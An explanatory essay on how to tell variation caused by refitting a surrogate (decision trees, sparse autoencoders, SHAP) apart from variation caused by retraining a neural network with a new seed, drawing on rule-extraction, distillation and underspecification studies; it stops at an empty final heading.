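# Telling surrogate-fitting variance apart from seed-to-seed variance in neural networks

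## How a surrogate is fitted, and two reasons it can change

A surrogate is a simple model, such as a decision tree, that an analyst fits to the outputs of a complicated model and then reads as an explanation of it. The complicated model is usually a trained neural network, whose behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numerical weights that nobody can read as a rule, whereas a tree with fifteen branching points fits on a page. If the tree gives the same answers as the network on nearly every input, the analyst has some grounds for treating it as a description of the network's behaviour. Researchers in the 1990s called this practice rule extraction. More recent papers call it model extraction or model distillation, and in distillation papers the network is the "teacher" and the surrogate is the "student".

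Training a network and fitting a surrogate to it both involve chance. Suppose a hospital trains a network to flag malignant tumours, fits a tree to it, and finds the patient's age at the top of the tree. A month later the hospital trains the network again on the same records with the same settings, fits another tree, and finds the shape of the tumour at the top. The second network may really depend more on shape and less on age, or the two networks may behave almost identically and the fitting procedure just happened to produce a different tree. Only the first would be a discovery about the networks rather than a side effect of the method, and we can't tell which happened from the two trees alone.

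### Growing a tree from a network's outputs

When training a network, software draws the initial weights at random and shuffles the order of the training examples. A single number, the training seed, fixes these choices. *Retraining* means training the network again with the same data and settings but a new training seed. Retrained networks can score equally well on held-out data and still behave differently on other inputs, a condition called underspecification.

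Next the analyst needs inputs to run through the network. The original training examples are often too few, because every split in a tree divides them, leaving only a handful of cases for the splits near the bottom. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik addressed this problem in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* with an algorithm called Trepan. Because a trained network can label any input, the analyst can invent inputs and have the network label as many as the tree requires. These invented inputs, together with any real ones the analyst includes, form the *query sample*, which the distillation literature also calls pseudo-data.

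The analyst has to decide what invented inputs should look like. Trepan draws each feature separately from its own distribution in the training data, so it can produce combinations that no real case would show. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) fit a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions to the training data and sample from that. In *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) stay closer to the real records by adding random noise to continuous features and flipping each ordinary yes-or-no feature with probability 0.1. Two analysts who choose different schemes may get different trees for reasons other than chance. Even under a single scheme, the inputs are drawn at random, and this draw is the main source of chance in the fitting.

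Recording the network's outputs on the query sample normally adds no randomness. A trained network gives the same output for the same input, unless someone has deliberately left a random component on.

Then comes the tree. The standard algorithms are greedy: they pick the best first split, then the best split within each of the two resulting groups, and so on down, without going back. "Best" needs a score, and a common one starts from the Gini impurity of a group of inputs,

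1 − Σ pₖ²

where pₖ is the share of the group that the network assigns to class k. The impurity is zero when the network puts the whole group in one class. A split earns a high score if the two groups it creates have a much lower impurity, on average and weighted by size, than the group it divided.

These scores are estimated from the query sample, so a different sample can produce a different tree. Suppose that, over the whole input distribution, splitting on age would lower the impurity by 0.205 and splitting on tumour shape would lower it by 0.200. If the gap estimated from a finite query sample has a standard error of 0.010, shape would come out ahead in about three samples out of ten, even though the network is the same and age is the better split for it. A different first split also affects every later split, because it sends different inputs to each side.

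Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of queries grows, their extracted tree converges to the tree that the greedy procedure would return if it could compute every score exactly. The proof assumes that this exact tree is well defined, which is less secure when candidate splits nearly tie, and it holds for one network and one input distribution. In practice samples are finite. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, Trepan uses at least 1,000 training examples and queries combined to choose each split. Some software also adds a little randomness, for instance in how it breaks ties. The *fitting seed* is the number that fixes these random choices, and a *refit* means fitting the surrogate again to the same network with a new query sample or a new fitting seed.

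The last step is to measure *fidelity*, how closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's on a stated set of inputs. For classifiers, Craven and Shavlik define it as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same class. Accuracy instead compares the tree with the true answers, so a tree that closely reproduces an inaccurate network has high fidelity but low accuracy. Across their four data sets, with trees of at most 15 internal nodes, average fidelity ranged from 85.7 percent for recognising promoters (a kind of DNA sequence) to 95.9 percent for congressional voting records.

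Chance also affects the measurement of a tree's fidelity, though not the tree itself. The heart-disease data that Craven and Shavlik used contain 303 patients, and ten-fold cross-validation leaves about 30 of them to test each tree. If a tree's true fidelity were 94 percent, an estimate from 30 cases would have a standard error of about four percentage points.

Two trees can also differ from each other even when both have high fidelity to the same network. The trees for the heart-disease networks averaged 94.1 percent fidelity. Two trees with that fidelity to the same network each disagree with it on 5.9 percent of the test inputs, and if those inputs don't overlap, the trees disagree with each other on up to 11.8 percent. Trees can differ in structure even when they classify every input identically. For example, one may split on age and then on shape, while the other splits on shape and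 then on age. A reader who takes the top split for the most important feature would conclude that age matters most from the first tree and that shape does from the second.

### One tree for each network

A common way to compare two networks is to train each from its own seed, fit one tree to each, and lay the trees side by side. Some notation makes the trouble with this plain. Choose any numerical property of a tree, say the threshold at its first split, or a 1 or 0 for whether age appears in its top three levels. Write μ₁ for the average of that property over all the refits one could make to the first network, and e₁ for the amount by which the one tree actually fitted departs from that average. Define μ₂ and e₂ likewise for the second network. The observed difference between the trees is then

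Y₁ − Y₂ = (μ₁ − μ₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

The first bracket is the difference between the networks, as measured by this surrogate method. The second is the difference due to chance in fitting the surrogates. The training seed and the refit changed together, so their effects are confounded. The comparison yields one number, and any split of it between the two brackets fits the data equally well.

Giving both networks the same query sample and fitting seed improves the inference. Fitting is then deterministic, so two different trees prove that the networks gave different outputs on at least some of the queries. This conclusion is weak, though, because networks from different training seeds will almost always disagree on some inputs, and where two splits are nearly tied, a few changed labels can be enough to swap the first split. Another query sample might produce identical trees from the same two networks.

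Bastani and colleagues trained ten random forests (large collections of decision trees that vote) and ten neural networks to predict the origin of wines, then compared the models by extracting one decision tree from each. Five of the networks had F1 scores of at least 0.955, and the rest scored at most 0.741 (F1 measures classification quality from 0 to 1). The feature "chlorides" did not appear in the top three layers of any tree from the five better networks, and its presence was almost perfectly correlated with poor performance.

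The networks certainly differed, since their scores did, but it is unclear whether "chlorides" has anything to do with the difference. A pattern across ten networks is much better evidence than a contrast between two. If the feature had appeared in four of the ten networks' trees purely by accident of fitting, the probability that all four belonged to the five poor networks would be 5 in 210, a little over 2 percent. But the data have 13 features, and Bastani and colleagues picked this one after examining the trees, so the chance that at least one feature would line up this well is a good deal higher. The finding is suggestive, and refitting the tree a few times for each network would have made it much easier to judge.

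Their second observation is less well supported. Trees from high-performing models tended to split on "alcohol" at a higher threshold (749.8 to 999.6) than trees from poor ones (574.4 to 837.3). But the ranges overlap, and with one tree per model, we can't tell how much a threshold changes when only the query sample changes.

Another example from the same paper offers stronger evidence because it includes a measurement that doesn't depend on the tree. Bastani and colleagues trained random forests to predict students' grades on ten random splits of a data set and extracted a tree from each. Gender appeared in seven of the ten trees. From that count alone, the three exceptions could be due to chance. But they also used the forests' own predictions to estimate the gap between the average predicted grades for male and female students. The gap was 0.31 to 0.70 points out of 20 for the seven forests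 whose trees included gender, and 0.11 to 0.32 for the other three. So whether gender appears in the tree does seem to reflect a difference between the forests. It is unclear what caused that difference, because each forest had both different training data and new random choices.

### The "consistency" of extracted rules

The confusion is at least as old as the rule-extraction literature, though researchers in that field knew that extracted rules could differ from the network. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, warned that extracted rules may make errors of omission and commission relative to the network. They attributed most of these errors to the combined effect of many weak connections that the rules leave out. They saw no way to limit the kinds of differences that would arise, short of copying the network outright.

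The field lacked a criterion that separated such errors from differences between networks. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) reviewed the methods of the day. *Understanding the data*, a web page that cites this review, lists four ways to judge the quality of extracted rules: accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency. A method is usually called consistent if the rules it produces after different training sessions classify unseen cases alike.

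On that reading, the criterion can't separate the two sources of variance, because each training session produces both a new network and a new extraction, and a failure could come from either. The criterion can also favor unfaithful extraction methods. If two networks disagree on many unseen cases, a perfectly faithful method should return rules that disagree on those cases too, and it would count as inconsistent. A method that returned the same rules every time, regardless of the network, would count as perfectly consistent.

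### What the distillation literature left open

Statisticians working on distillation have since drawn the distinction explicitly. Zhou and colleagues call the changes in a student model that come from drawing a new query sample while the teacher stays fixed "Monte Carlo variability", and they distinguish it from uncertainty about the teacher itself. Their method controls the first source by enlarging the query sample until a repeat would probably select the same structure. They call this a first step and say they did not consider the second source. They think controlling the second source would require a way of quantifying uncertainty for each type of learning algorithm separately. The brute-force alternative is bootstrapping, which means training many teachers on resampled data, but they worry that it would require too much computation and give unreliable estimates.

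Their second source differs somewhat from variation between training seeds. They describe it as irreducible without more training data, so it depends on which examples happened to be in the training set, whereas retraining with a new seed keeps the data the same. Seed variation is therefore easier to study, because it requires more computation but no new data. A method that holds one teacher fixed can't measure either kind of variation.

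Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2024), in *Approximation trees*, study the special case of trees. They report that common methods don't produce a single stable tree even when the teacher is fixed, and they propose a statistical test to stabilise each split. Their method uses uncertainty about the teacher only to decide when to stop growing the tree, and only for teachers, such as random forests, that provide an estimate of their own uncertainty. When they first described the method, they left for future work whether a teacher trained on another sample would lead to a different tree. The experiments in the appendices don't test this either. In one of them, they replace the forest with a small neural network, with a single hidden layer of five units, trained on breast-cancer data. They examine how tree structures vary over 100 repetitions, all fitted to that one network.

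## Variation when the surrogate is refitted to the same network

When an analyst fits several trees to the same network, the average μ is the same for every tree, so any difference between the trees comes from the fitting. The variance of a tree's property across these refits is the *refit variance*. The analyst needs to know roughly how large it is before drawing conclusions from a difference between two networks.

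Refit variance has three sources. The first is sampling noise, which comes from the random draw of query inputs and shrinks as the analyst draws more of them. The second is optimiser noise, which comes from random choices inside the fitting procedure, such as the initial weights of a surrogate trained by gradient descent. It persists until the analyst fixes the fitting seed, and even then the other surrogates the procedure could have returned are only hidden. The third is near-equivalent solutions, which are different surrogates that imitate the network about equally well. If none is better than the others, no amount of data will single one out, and slight sampling or optimiser noise determines which one the analyst gets.

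### How nearly tied splits trade places

In the earlier example, age was the better first split by a small margin, but tumour shape was chosen in about three samples out of ten. The standard error of the estimated gap falls with the square root of the number of queries. To reduce the share of samples that choose shape to one in twenty, the analyst would therefore need about eleven times as many queries. If the true gap were a tenth as large, the analyst would need over a thousand times the original number. If the two features were exactly tied, for example because one was a copy of the other, more queries wouldn't help.

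The test in *Approximation trees* builds on this arithmetic. In practice, an analyst knows only the gap d estimated from one sample of n queries, and wants to know how likely a second sample is to reverse the order of the two splits. Both samples contain error, so the difference between their estimates has variance 2σ²/n, where σ² is the variance contributed by a single query. The probability of a reversal falls below a tolerance α once

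n > 2z²σ² / d²

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α (about 1.64 if α is 0.05). A node usually has many candidate splits, so the procedure adds up the reversal probabilities for all the rivals and keeps drawing queries until the total drops below α. It also has a cap, to limit computing time. On reaching the cap it takes whichever split is ahead, and the tie remains unresolved.

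### A hundred trees from one forest

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker tried the procedure on simulated data with five features and a yes-or-no outcome. They trained one random forest on 1,000 examples, kept it fixed, and fitted a five-layer tree to it 100 times at each of three caps on query points per node (10⁴, 10⁵ and 10⁶). All 100 trees had the same structure only at the 10⁶ cap. The conditions were favourable because they had designed the data to be almost tree-shaped. The numbers don't carry over to neural networks because the teacher was a forest, but the arithmetic of near-ties applies to the outputs of any model.

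The problem did not show up in fidelity. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95 percent of new inputs on average, and raising the cap brought no significant improvement. In further tests on real data, in the appendices to the published version of *Approximation trees*, fidelity and accuracy also stayed the same when the cap changed. An analyst who stopped adding queries once fidelity levelled off would have stopped much too early to get a reproducible tree.

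They also fitted trees to a forest that diagnoses severe depression from an 88-question survey of 836 people. With up to 500,000 query points per split, the most common tree appeared in 86 of 100 runs. They suggest that the best splits may be practically indistinguishable because there are so many questions and cut-off values to choose from, so the procedure keeps reaching the 500,000-point limit.

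For the small breast-cancer network from the same appendices, raising the cap from 5,000 to 50,000 also reduced the number of distinct structures. Trees fitted without the test, from a sample of fixed size, were slightly steadier for this network than for a forest on the same task. The appendices attribute this to the task being easy and the network's predicted probabilities being close to 0 or 1. One tiny network is limited evidence, but it suggests that refit variance depends on the model being explained as well as on the surrogate method.

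Zhou and colleagues ran a similar experiment that shows which splits change between runs. They trained a forest to classify breast masses from mammograms as benign or malignant, then fitted a tree of depth three to it 100 times, using 1,000 queries each time. The most common tree appeared in 44 runs. The second most common appeared in 20 and differed only in the last split, which used a different age band. Both of these trees split first on whether the mass had an irregular shape, but in at least 27 other runs the tree split first on whether the mass had a well-defined margin.

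When the method could enlarge the sample to as many as 100,000 queries, all 100 runs gave the same tree. On a second breast-cancer data set, the share of the most common tree rose from 11 percent to 94 percent. The leading trees for that data set split on the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, which measure nearly the same thing, so it isn't surprising that the choice between these trees is close.

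Their method compares whole trees instead of one split at a time. When they ran the split-by-split test from *Approximation trees* under the same cap, a fifth of the mammogram trees still had the other feature at the top, and on the second data set the most common tree appeared in only 14 percent of runs. At depth seven, though, their own method seemed to add no stability on the second dataset, because so many candidate trees performed alike that telling them apart would have required an infeasible number of queries. Reproducibility therefore depends heavily on how detailed a tree the analyst wants.

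Zhou and colleagues also fitted formulas, using a search that randomly mutates and recombines candidates. On the mammogram data, the share of runs that produced the most common formula rose from 66 to 83 percent with the larger samples, whereas for trees it had reached 100 percent. They note that this kind of search easily gets stuck in local optima. Some of the remaining variation may therefore be optimiser noise, although the experiment didn't separate it from sampling noise.

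### Sparse autoencoders with different starting weights

Optimiser noise is easier to isolate in sparse autoencoders, which are surrogates for one part of a network. At any given layer, a language model represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers, its activations. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns this list into a much longer one that is almost entirely zeros, and a decoder, which rebuilds the original list from the few nonzero entries. Each entry of the longer list corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Researchers call these entries features, because many of them respond to something a person can name, such as percent signs. (They are learned, unlike input features such as age.)

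Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same network with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed for the initial weights. They matched the features of two autoencoders one-to-one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, to make the paired directions as similar as possible on average. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular).

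Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 percent of their features. Autoencoders with about 33,000 features, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent. Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the many local optima of the autoencoder's loss function. Some of the features without counterparts were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatically written description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it would be active. The feature matched to it in the other autoencoder pointed in an almost unrelated direction, with a similarity of 0.10.

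This variation would not have been visible with a single seed. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its public collection, started from the same seed. Other researchers had used that collection to match features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the success of that matching probably depended on the shared seed.

### Different axes for the same subspace

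When a feature does not reappear in a new autoencoder, the information it captured may be missing, or it may be represented by different features. To investigate this, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and again differing only in their initial weights. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders contained a feature with a similarity to it of at least 0.7.

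The average feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. About 52 percent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of runs, while 9.8 percent were unstable, reappearing in 5 percent or fewer. As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens (words or word fragments), the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 percent.

They then compared the directions of the stable and unstable features. Effective rank measures how many dimensions a set of directions spreads over. As a fraction of the available dimensions, it was 0.59 to 0.65 for the unstable features and 0.80 to 0.81 for the stable ones. This difference alone is weak evidence, because there were about five times as many stable features and a smaller set of directions tends to have a lower effective rank. In a more direct test, the main dimensions spanned by one autoencoder's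 unstable features accurately accounted for the unstable features of another, even though the individual features hardly ever matched.

This could happen if some of the network's activations lie in a subspace with no preferred axes, where many sets of axes describe the activations equally well. Each autoencoder would then learn its own set. Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this was enough to produce the pattern, using artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 in a single two-dimensional plane. Across seeds, the ordinary features reappeared almost every time, and those in the plane only about a quarter of the time. They acknowledge that this shows the mechanism can produce instability, not that it produces all the instability in real language models.

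The unstable features also contributed less to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. Removing some of the stable features damaged it far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The amount of instability depended on the autoencoder's design. The figures above come from autoencoders that keep only the 64 largest entries for each token. An older design, which penalises the total size of the entries, had only 0.3 percent unstable features at similar sparsity, but it was a less faithful surrogate, accounting for 83 percent of the variance in the activations instead of 89 percent.

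*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence. In two models that turn text into numerical representations, about 70 percent of the features in autoencoders with around 4,000 features had matches in every larger autoencoder trained, up to 131,000 features. Between 26 and 59 percent of features were shared by autoencoders trained on different kinds of data. These comparisons varied size and data rather than the seed alone, so the percentages can't be compared directly with those of Paulo and Belrose, but they are consistent with the stable majority that Gerasimov and colleagues found.

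### SHAP explanations of a fixed model

SHAP explains a single prediction by dividing it among the input features. For each feature, it averages how much the model's output changes when that feature's value becomes known, over many sets of features that are already known. The model can't run with inputs missing, so the software fills in the unknown ones from a sample of data rows called the background. Kernel SHAP, a variant, fits a weighted linear model to the resulting outputs. This linear model is also a surrogate, but for one input at a time.

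*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) kept the model and the input fixed while changing the background data. The study drew 100 background rows with each of five seeds and compared the resulting explanations in pairs. For a neural network designed for tabular data, the lists of the top three features disagreed by more than a reference level in 24 to 49 percent of comparisons, depending on the data set. The reference level came from a statistical model of slightly shuffled rankings. The worst case was a data set of borrowers, where even the top feature differed in 42.9 percent of comparisons. On two smaller data sets, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96 percent of runs.

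The attributions changed little in size between runs, and the differences almost never exceeded a corresponding reference level. When several features have nearly equal shares, slight changes in those shares can reorder the features, as with nearly tied splits.

Hwang and colleagues caution that they can't control every random choice the software makes about which sets of features to try. That matters less for the borrower data, which have ten features and so only 1,024 possible sets, all within the computing budget. The background rows should account for most of the variation in that case.

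Replacing the random rows with 100 cluster centres made the explanations vary much less between runs, but it also shifted them away from those based on the full training data. For a decision tree on the borrower data, 89 percent of the top-three lists differed from the full-data list by more than the reference level, compared with 6 percent with random rows. Hwang and colleagues point out that a compressed background changes the quantity that SHAP estimates. An analyst who looked only at agreement between runs would have wrongly preferred the cluster centres.

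### The difference to expect from an unchanged network

Repeated refits show how much two surrogates are likely to differ when the network hasn't changed. If each tree structure turns up with frequency p, two independent refits have the same structure with probability Σp², summed over the structures. For the depression questionnaire, two refits to the same forest would give different trees about a quarter of the time, even though one tree appears in 86 of 100 runs. For the mammogram trees with 1,000 queries, two refits would differ about 72 percent of the time, and their top splits would differ at least 39 percent of the time. Different top features in two such trees, each fitted to its own network, would therefore be very weak evidence that the networks differ.

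After Zhou and colleagues enlarged the samples, all 100 mammogram trees were identical, which puts the chance that another refit would produce a different tree below about 3 percent. Different trees from two models would therefore be good evidence that their outputs differ, though that difference could be tiny where two splits are nearly tied.

If sparse autoencoders trained on two versions of a model like Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of their features, that would not by itself show that the model had changed, because Paulo and Belrose found equally low overlap between autoencoders trained on the same model. Subspaces are better to compare because they recur across autoencoder seeds. But a retrained network may represent the same information along different directions, so the analyst would first have to align the two sets of activations. With SHAP on the borrower data, a change in the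 top-ranked feature for the same applicant would mean little unless the new feature stayed first across several background datasets.

These figures don't transfer to other problems. With the same method and 1,000 queries, two trees fitted to one forest would differ about 72 percent of the time on the mammogram data and more than 95 percent of the time on the other breast-cancer data. An analyst comparing two networks therefore has to refit the surrogate several times to each, with the same settings as in the comparison.

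## Variation when the network is retrained with a different seed

When the analyst retrains the network instead of only refitting the tree, the average μ can change too. The size of the change depends on how much the retrained networks differ on the inputs the analyst queries. On inputs like the training data, retrained networks usually have almost the same accuracy, though they disagree on many individual cases. On unfamiliar inputs, even their accuracy can differ considerably.

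### What the training seed controls

The training seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples. In many networks it also fixes which units dropout randomly switches off at each training step, and how data augmentation randomly flips, shifts or crops the training images. Software can draw all of these from a single seed or give each its own. Separate seeds let a researcher vary one source of randomness while holding the others fixed.

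Training can give different results even when the seed is fixed. Graphics processors add numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary from run to run. Because the hardware rounds after each addition, a different order can give a slightly different total. Summers and Dinneen reported in 2021 that changing a single bit in the starting weights led to as much disagreement between the final networks as changing every random choice. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, replicated the result but found that it depends on how long training lasts. An analyst who plans to refit a surrogate should therefore save the trained weights, since retraining with the same seed may produce a different network.

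### Underspecification

The formal definition comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure takes data drawn from a distribution P and returns a predictor f from some class F, such as all the functions that a given network could compute with different weights. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss on new data from the same distribution,

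R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

where ℓ measures how bad the prediction f(X) is when the true answer is Y. Let F* be the set of predictors in F whose risk is close to the lowest possible. The procedure is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*. Held-out data from P can't separate them, because they all score about equally well. This does no harm if they also behave alike on other data, but often they don't.

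D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine the growth rate but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give a rate of 0.3. Such pairs fit the early data equally well, but their predictions for the peak of the epidemic can differ by orders of magnitude. Which pair the fitting procedure returns depends on its starting value of D.

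Underspecification shows up as differences between retrained networks, so it is a more likely reason for a surrogate to change with the seed than a flaw in the training data. For example, if doctors drew ink marks around the skin lesions they thought were cancerous, any network trained on those photographs would predict better by relying on the ink, and retraining would mostly reproduce the fault.

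### Fifty retrainings of an image classifier

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on the ImageNet collection of photographs, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned a larger model, BiT, 30 times on ImageNet. All 30 runs started from the same pretrained weights, so they don't show variation from pretraining. Their study of the language model BERT varied both stages. The BiT runs also used three different schemes for setting the initial weights of the fine-tuning stage, so the seed was not the only thing that changed.

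They then tested the networks on two kinds of unfamiliar images. ImageNet-C contains copies of the ImageNet test images with artificial damage, such as pixelation or blur. ObjectNet contains new photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets. The ImageNet-C results are for the most severe level of damage.

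| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet images, but the standard deviation of their accuracy was more than twenty times as large on pixelated images. A network's ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on the damaged images, since every correlation had a confidence interval that included zero.

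Pairs of ResNet-50 networks gave different answers on 16 percent of ImageNet images and 51 percent of ObjectNet images. For BiT, the figures were 6 and 25 percent. Much of the increase from ImageNet to ObjectNet may be due to harder images. ResNet-50 gets about 24 percent of ImageNet and 74 percent of ObjectNet wrong, so its disagreement rate is roughly two-thirds of its error rate on both datasets. For BiT, it is about half on both.

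The spread in ObjectNet accuracy is small enough that chance might explain it. Equally good networks will get different borderline images right, so their scores on a finite set of images will differ slightly. D'Amour and colleagues checked this with a permutation test, which compares the observed spread in accuracy with the spread that would arise if the errors on each image were assigned to networks at random. In effect, if 20 of the 50 networks got an image wrong, the test assigns those 20 errors to 20 randomly chosen networks. After doing this for every image, it recalculates each network's accuracy, and it repeats the process many times. This preserves the number of networks that get each image wrong but removes any tendency for one network to be consistently better than another. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the accuracies are at least as spread out as the observed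 ones.

On ImageNet, the p-values were 0.203 for ResNet-50 and 0.474 for BiT, so the networks' accuracies varied about as much as they would if errors were scattered at random. On ObjectNet, the p-values were 0.002 and 0.000 (to three decimal places), so some networks really were better than others at recognising these objects. D'Amour and colleagues treat the p-values as descriptive. Two networks with equal accuracy on ImageNet still disagreed on about one image in six, so the ImageNet result doesn't mean that the networks were the same.

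### Cameras and skin types

Their medical studies are smaller, with ten networks each that differ only in the random initial weights of the fine-tuning stage. One set of networks detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks' performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set (p = 0.007). Two of the ten networks had nearly identical calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) for each of the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different calibration for the new one.

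The other set of networks classifies skin conditions. The permutation test checked whether their accuracy for particular skin types depended on the seed more than their overall accuracy did. Accuracy is noisier for small groups of patients, so the test shuffled the skin-type labels among the test images and measured how much accuracy varied between networks on random groups of the same sizes. Only accuracy for type IV, with 798 images, varied noticeably more than accuracy for random groups of that size (p = 0.03). Types II, III and V had p-values of 0.29, 0.54 and 0.42.

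This is weak evidence because, with four independent comparisons, the probability of getting at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower by luck is about 11 percent. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

### Jordan's case that most seeds are equally good

Jordan argues that the change in test accuracy researchers see when they retrain a network is mostly an effect of the finite test set. He trained a small ResNet 60,000 times with different seeds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. The average accuracy was 94.42 percent, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points, a gap that many researchers would take seriously.

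He then divided the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some seeds produce better networks, the networks that do well on one half should also do well on the other. But the top quarter of networks on the first half scored only 0.02 points above the average of all the networks on the second, so picking the best of many seeds by test accuracy would have been almost useless.

The explanation is that the networks' errors are nearly independent from one image to the next. For example, 36.2 percent of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7 percent another. Under independence, 21.97 percent should get both right, and 21.83 percent did. If all errors are independent, the variance of test accuracy is

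(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

where n is the number of test images and εᵢ is the share of networks that get image i wrong. This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. From the small excess, Jordan estimates how much accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of similar images. The answer is a standard deviation of 0.033 points, which means one-twentieth of the variance seen on the test set.

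Jordan also gives a reason to expect such variation even when no seed is better than another. Groups of retrained networks tend to be calibrated. For example, among the images that 30 to 40 percent of the networks label "cat", about 30 to 40 percent are cats. For two-class problems, Jordan proves that if calibration holds exactly and all the networks are equally good, the expected variance of the test error is the average error rate divided by twice the number of test cases. With an error rate of 5 percent and 1,000 test cases, that gives a standard deviation of half a percentage point. He checked the formula on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, and its predictions closely matched the observed spread (R² = 0.996).

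### Where the two accounts agree and differ

The two studies agree on familiar data. The permutation test on ImageNet essentially assumes independent errors, and D'Amour and colleagues found no clear departure from that assumption.

They also agree that accuracy varies more from seed to seed on unfamiliar data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and applied the same correction for finite test sets. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet images and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. In a group of 50 such networks, we should expect two to differ by more than a point on the drawings. He reports this as an exception to his main conclusion and says the reason is unknown. His other exception is unstable training. When he fine-tuned the larger version of BERT to recognise paraphrases, the corrected standard deviation was 2.08 points, compared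 with 0.21 for the smaller version.

The test set's limited size also can't explain how much accuracy on pixelated images varies across networks. ImageNet-C has 50,000 images at each level of damage. If errors were independent, an average accuracy of 19.7 percent would give a standard deviation across networks of at most about 0.18 points. The observed standard deviation was 2.4 points, about thirteen times as large.

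The objection is stronger for the retina study. The set of images from the new camera was about one-thirteenth the size of the ordinary test set (287 images against 3,712), so we should expect more spread on the new-camera images even if all ten networks were equally good. The reported test compares the two standard deviations and doesn't obviously allow for this. The calibration curves are more persuasive, although they come from only two networks.

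The accounts differ mainly in what they count as a difference between networks. Jordan compares overall accuracy and concludes that, in standard training, almost all seeds are equally good. D'Amour and colleagues examine whether networks with equal accuracy are interchangeable and conclude that they often aren't. Both can be right, since Jordan also re-proves a result by Jiang and colleagues that, if a training procedure is perfectly calibrated in the sense above, two retrained networks will disagree as often as each is wrong. Such networks with a 5.6 percent error rate would disagree on 5.6 percent of inputs, however similar their accuracies.

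Neither study fitted surrogates, but the findings may carry over to them, because a tree's split scores are averages over many query inputs, much as accuracy is an average over many test images. If the disagreements between two networks are scattered independently across inputs, they should mostly cancel out in those averages, and a tree fitted to a large sample of realistic inputs may hardly change with the seed unless two splits are nearly tied. But query samples often contain unrealistic inputs, as Trepan's can. The networks may differ more systematically on such inputs, and those differences wouldn't cancel. If this is right, network variance depends heavily on the query sample, and an estimate from one sampling scheme may not hold for another.

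The distinction between real and apparent variation also matters in medical imaging, where test sets are often tiny. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) found that standard deviations across seeds in earlier studies ranged from 0.002 to 0.024 on performance scales from 0 to 1. They added a typical value of 0.01 to a statistical model of how often researchers wrongly claim that one method beats another. With this variation included, even a six-point advantage in accuracy on fewer than 300 test cases left more than a 5 percent chance that the other method was actually better. A one-point advantage was unreliable however large the test set.

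That last result follows from assuming that seed variation doesn't shrink as the test set grows. The standard deviations came from test sets of only 16 to 188 cases, so some of the variation is probably the finite-sample noise that Jordan describes, which does shrink. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may be too pessimistic for large test sets, though they expect variation within subgroups of patients to remain substantial.

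### Which random choices matter most

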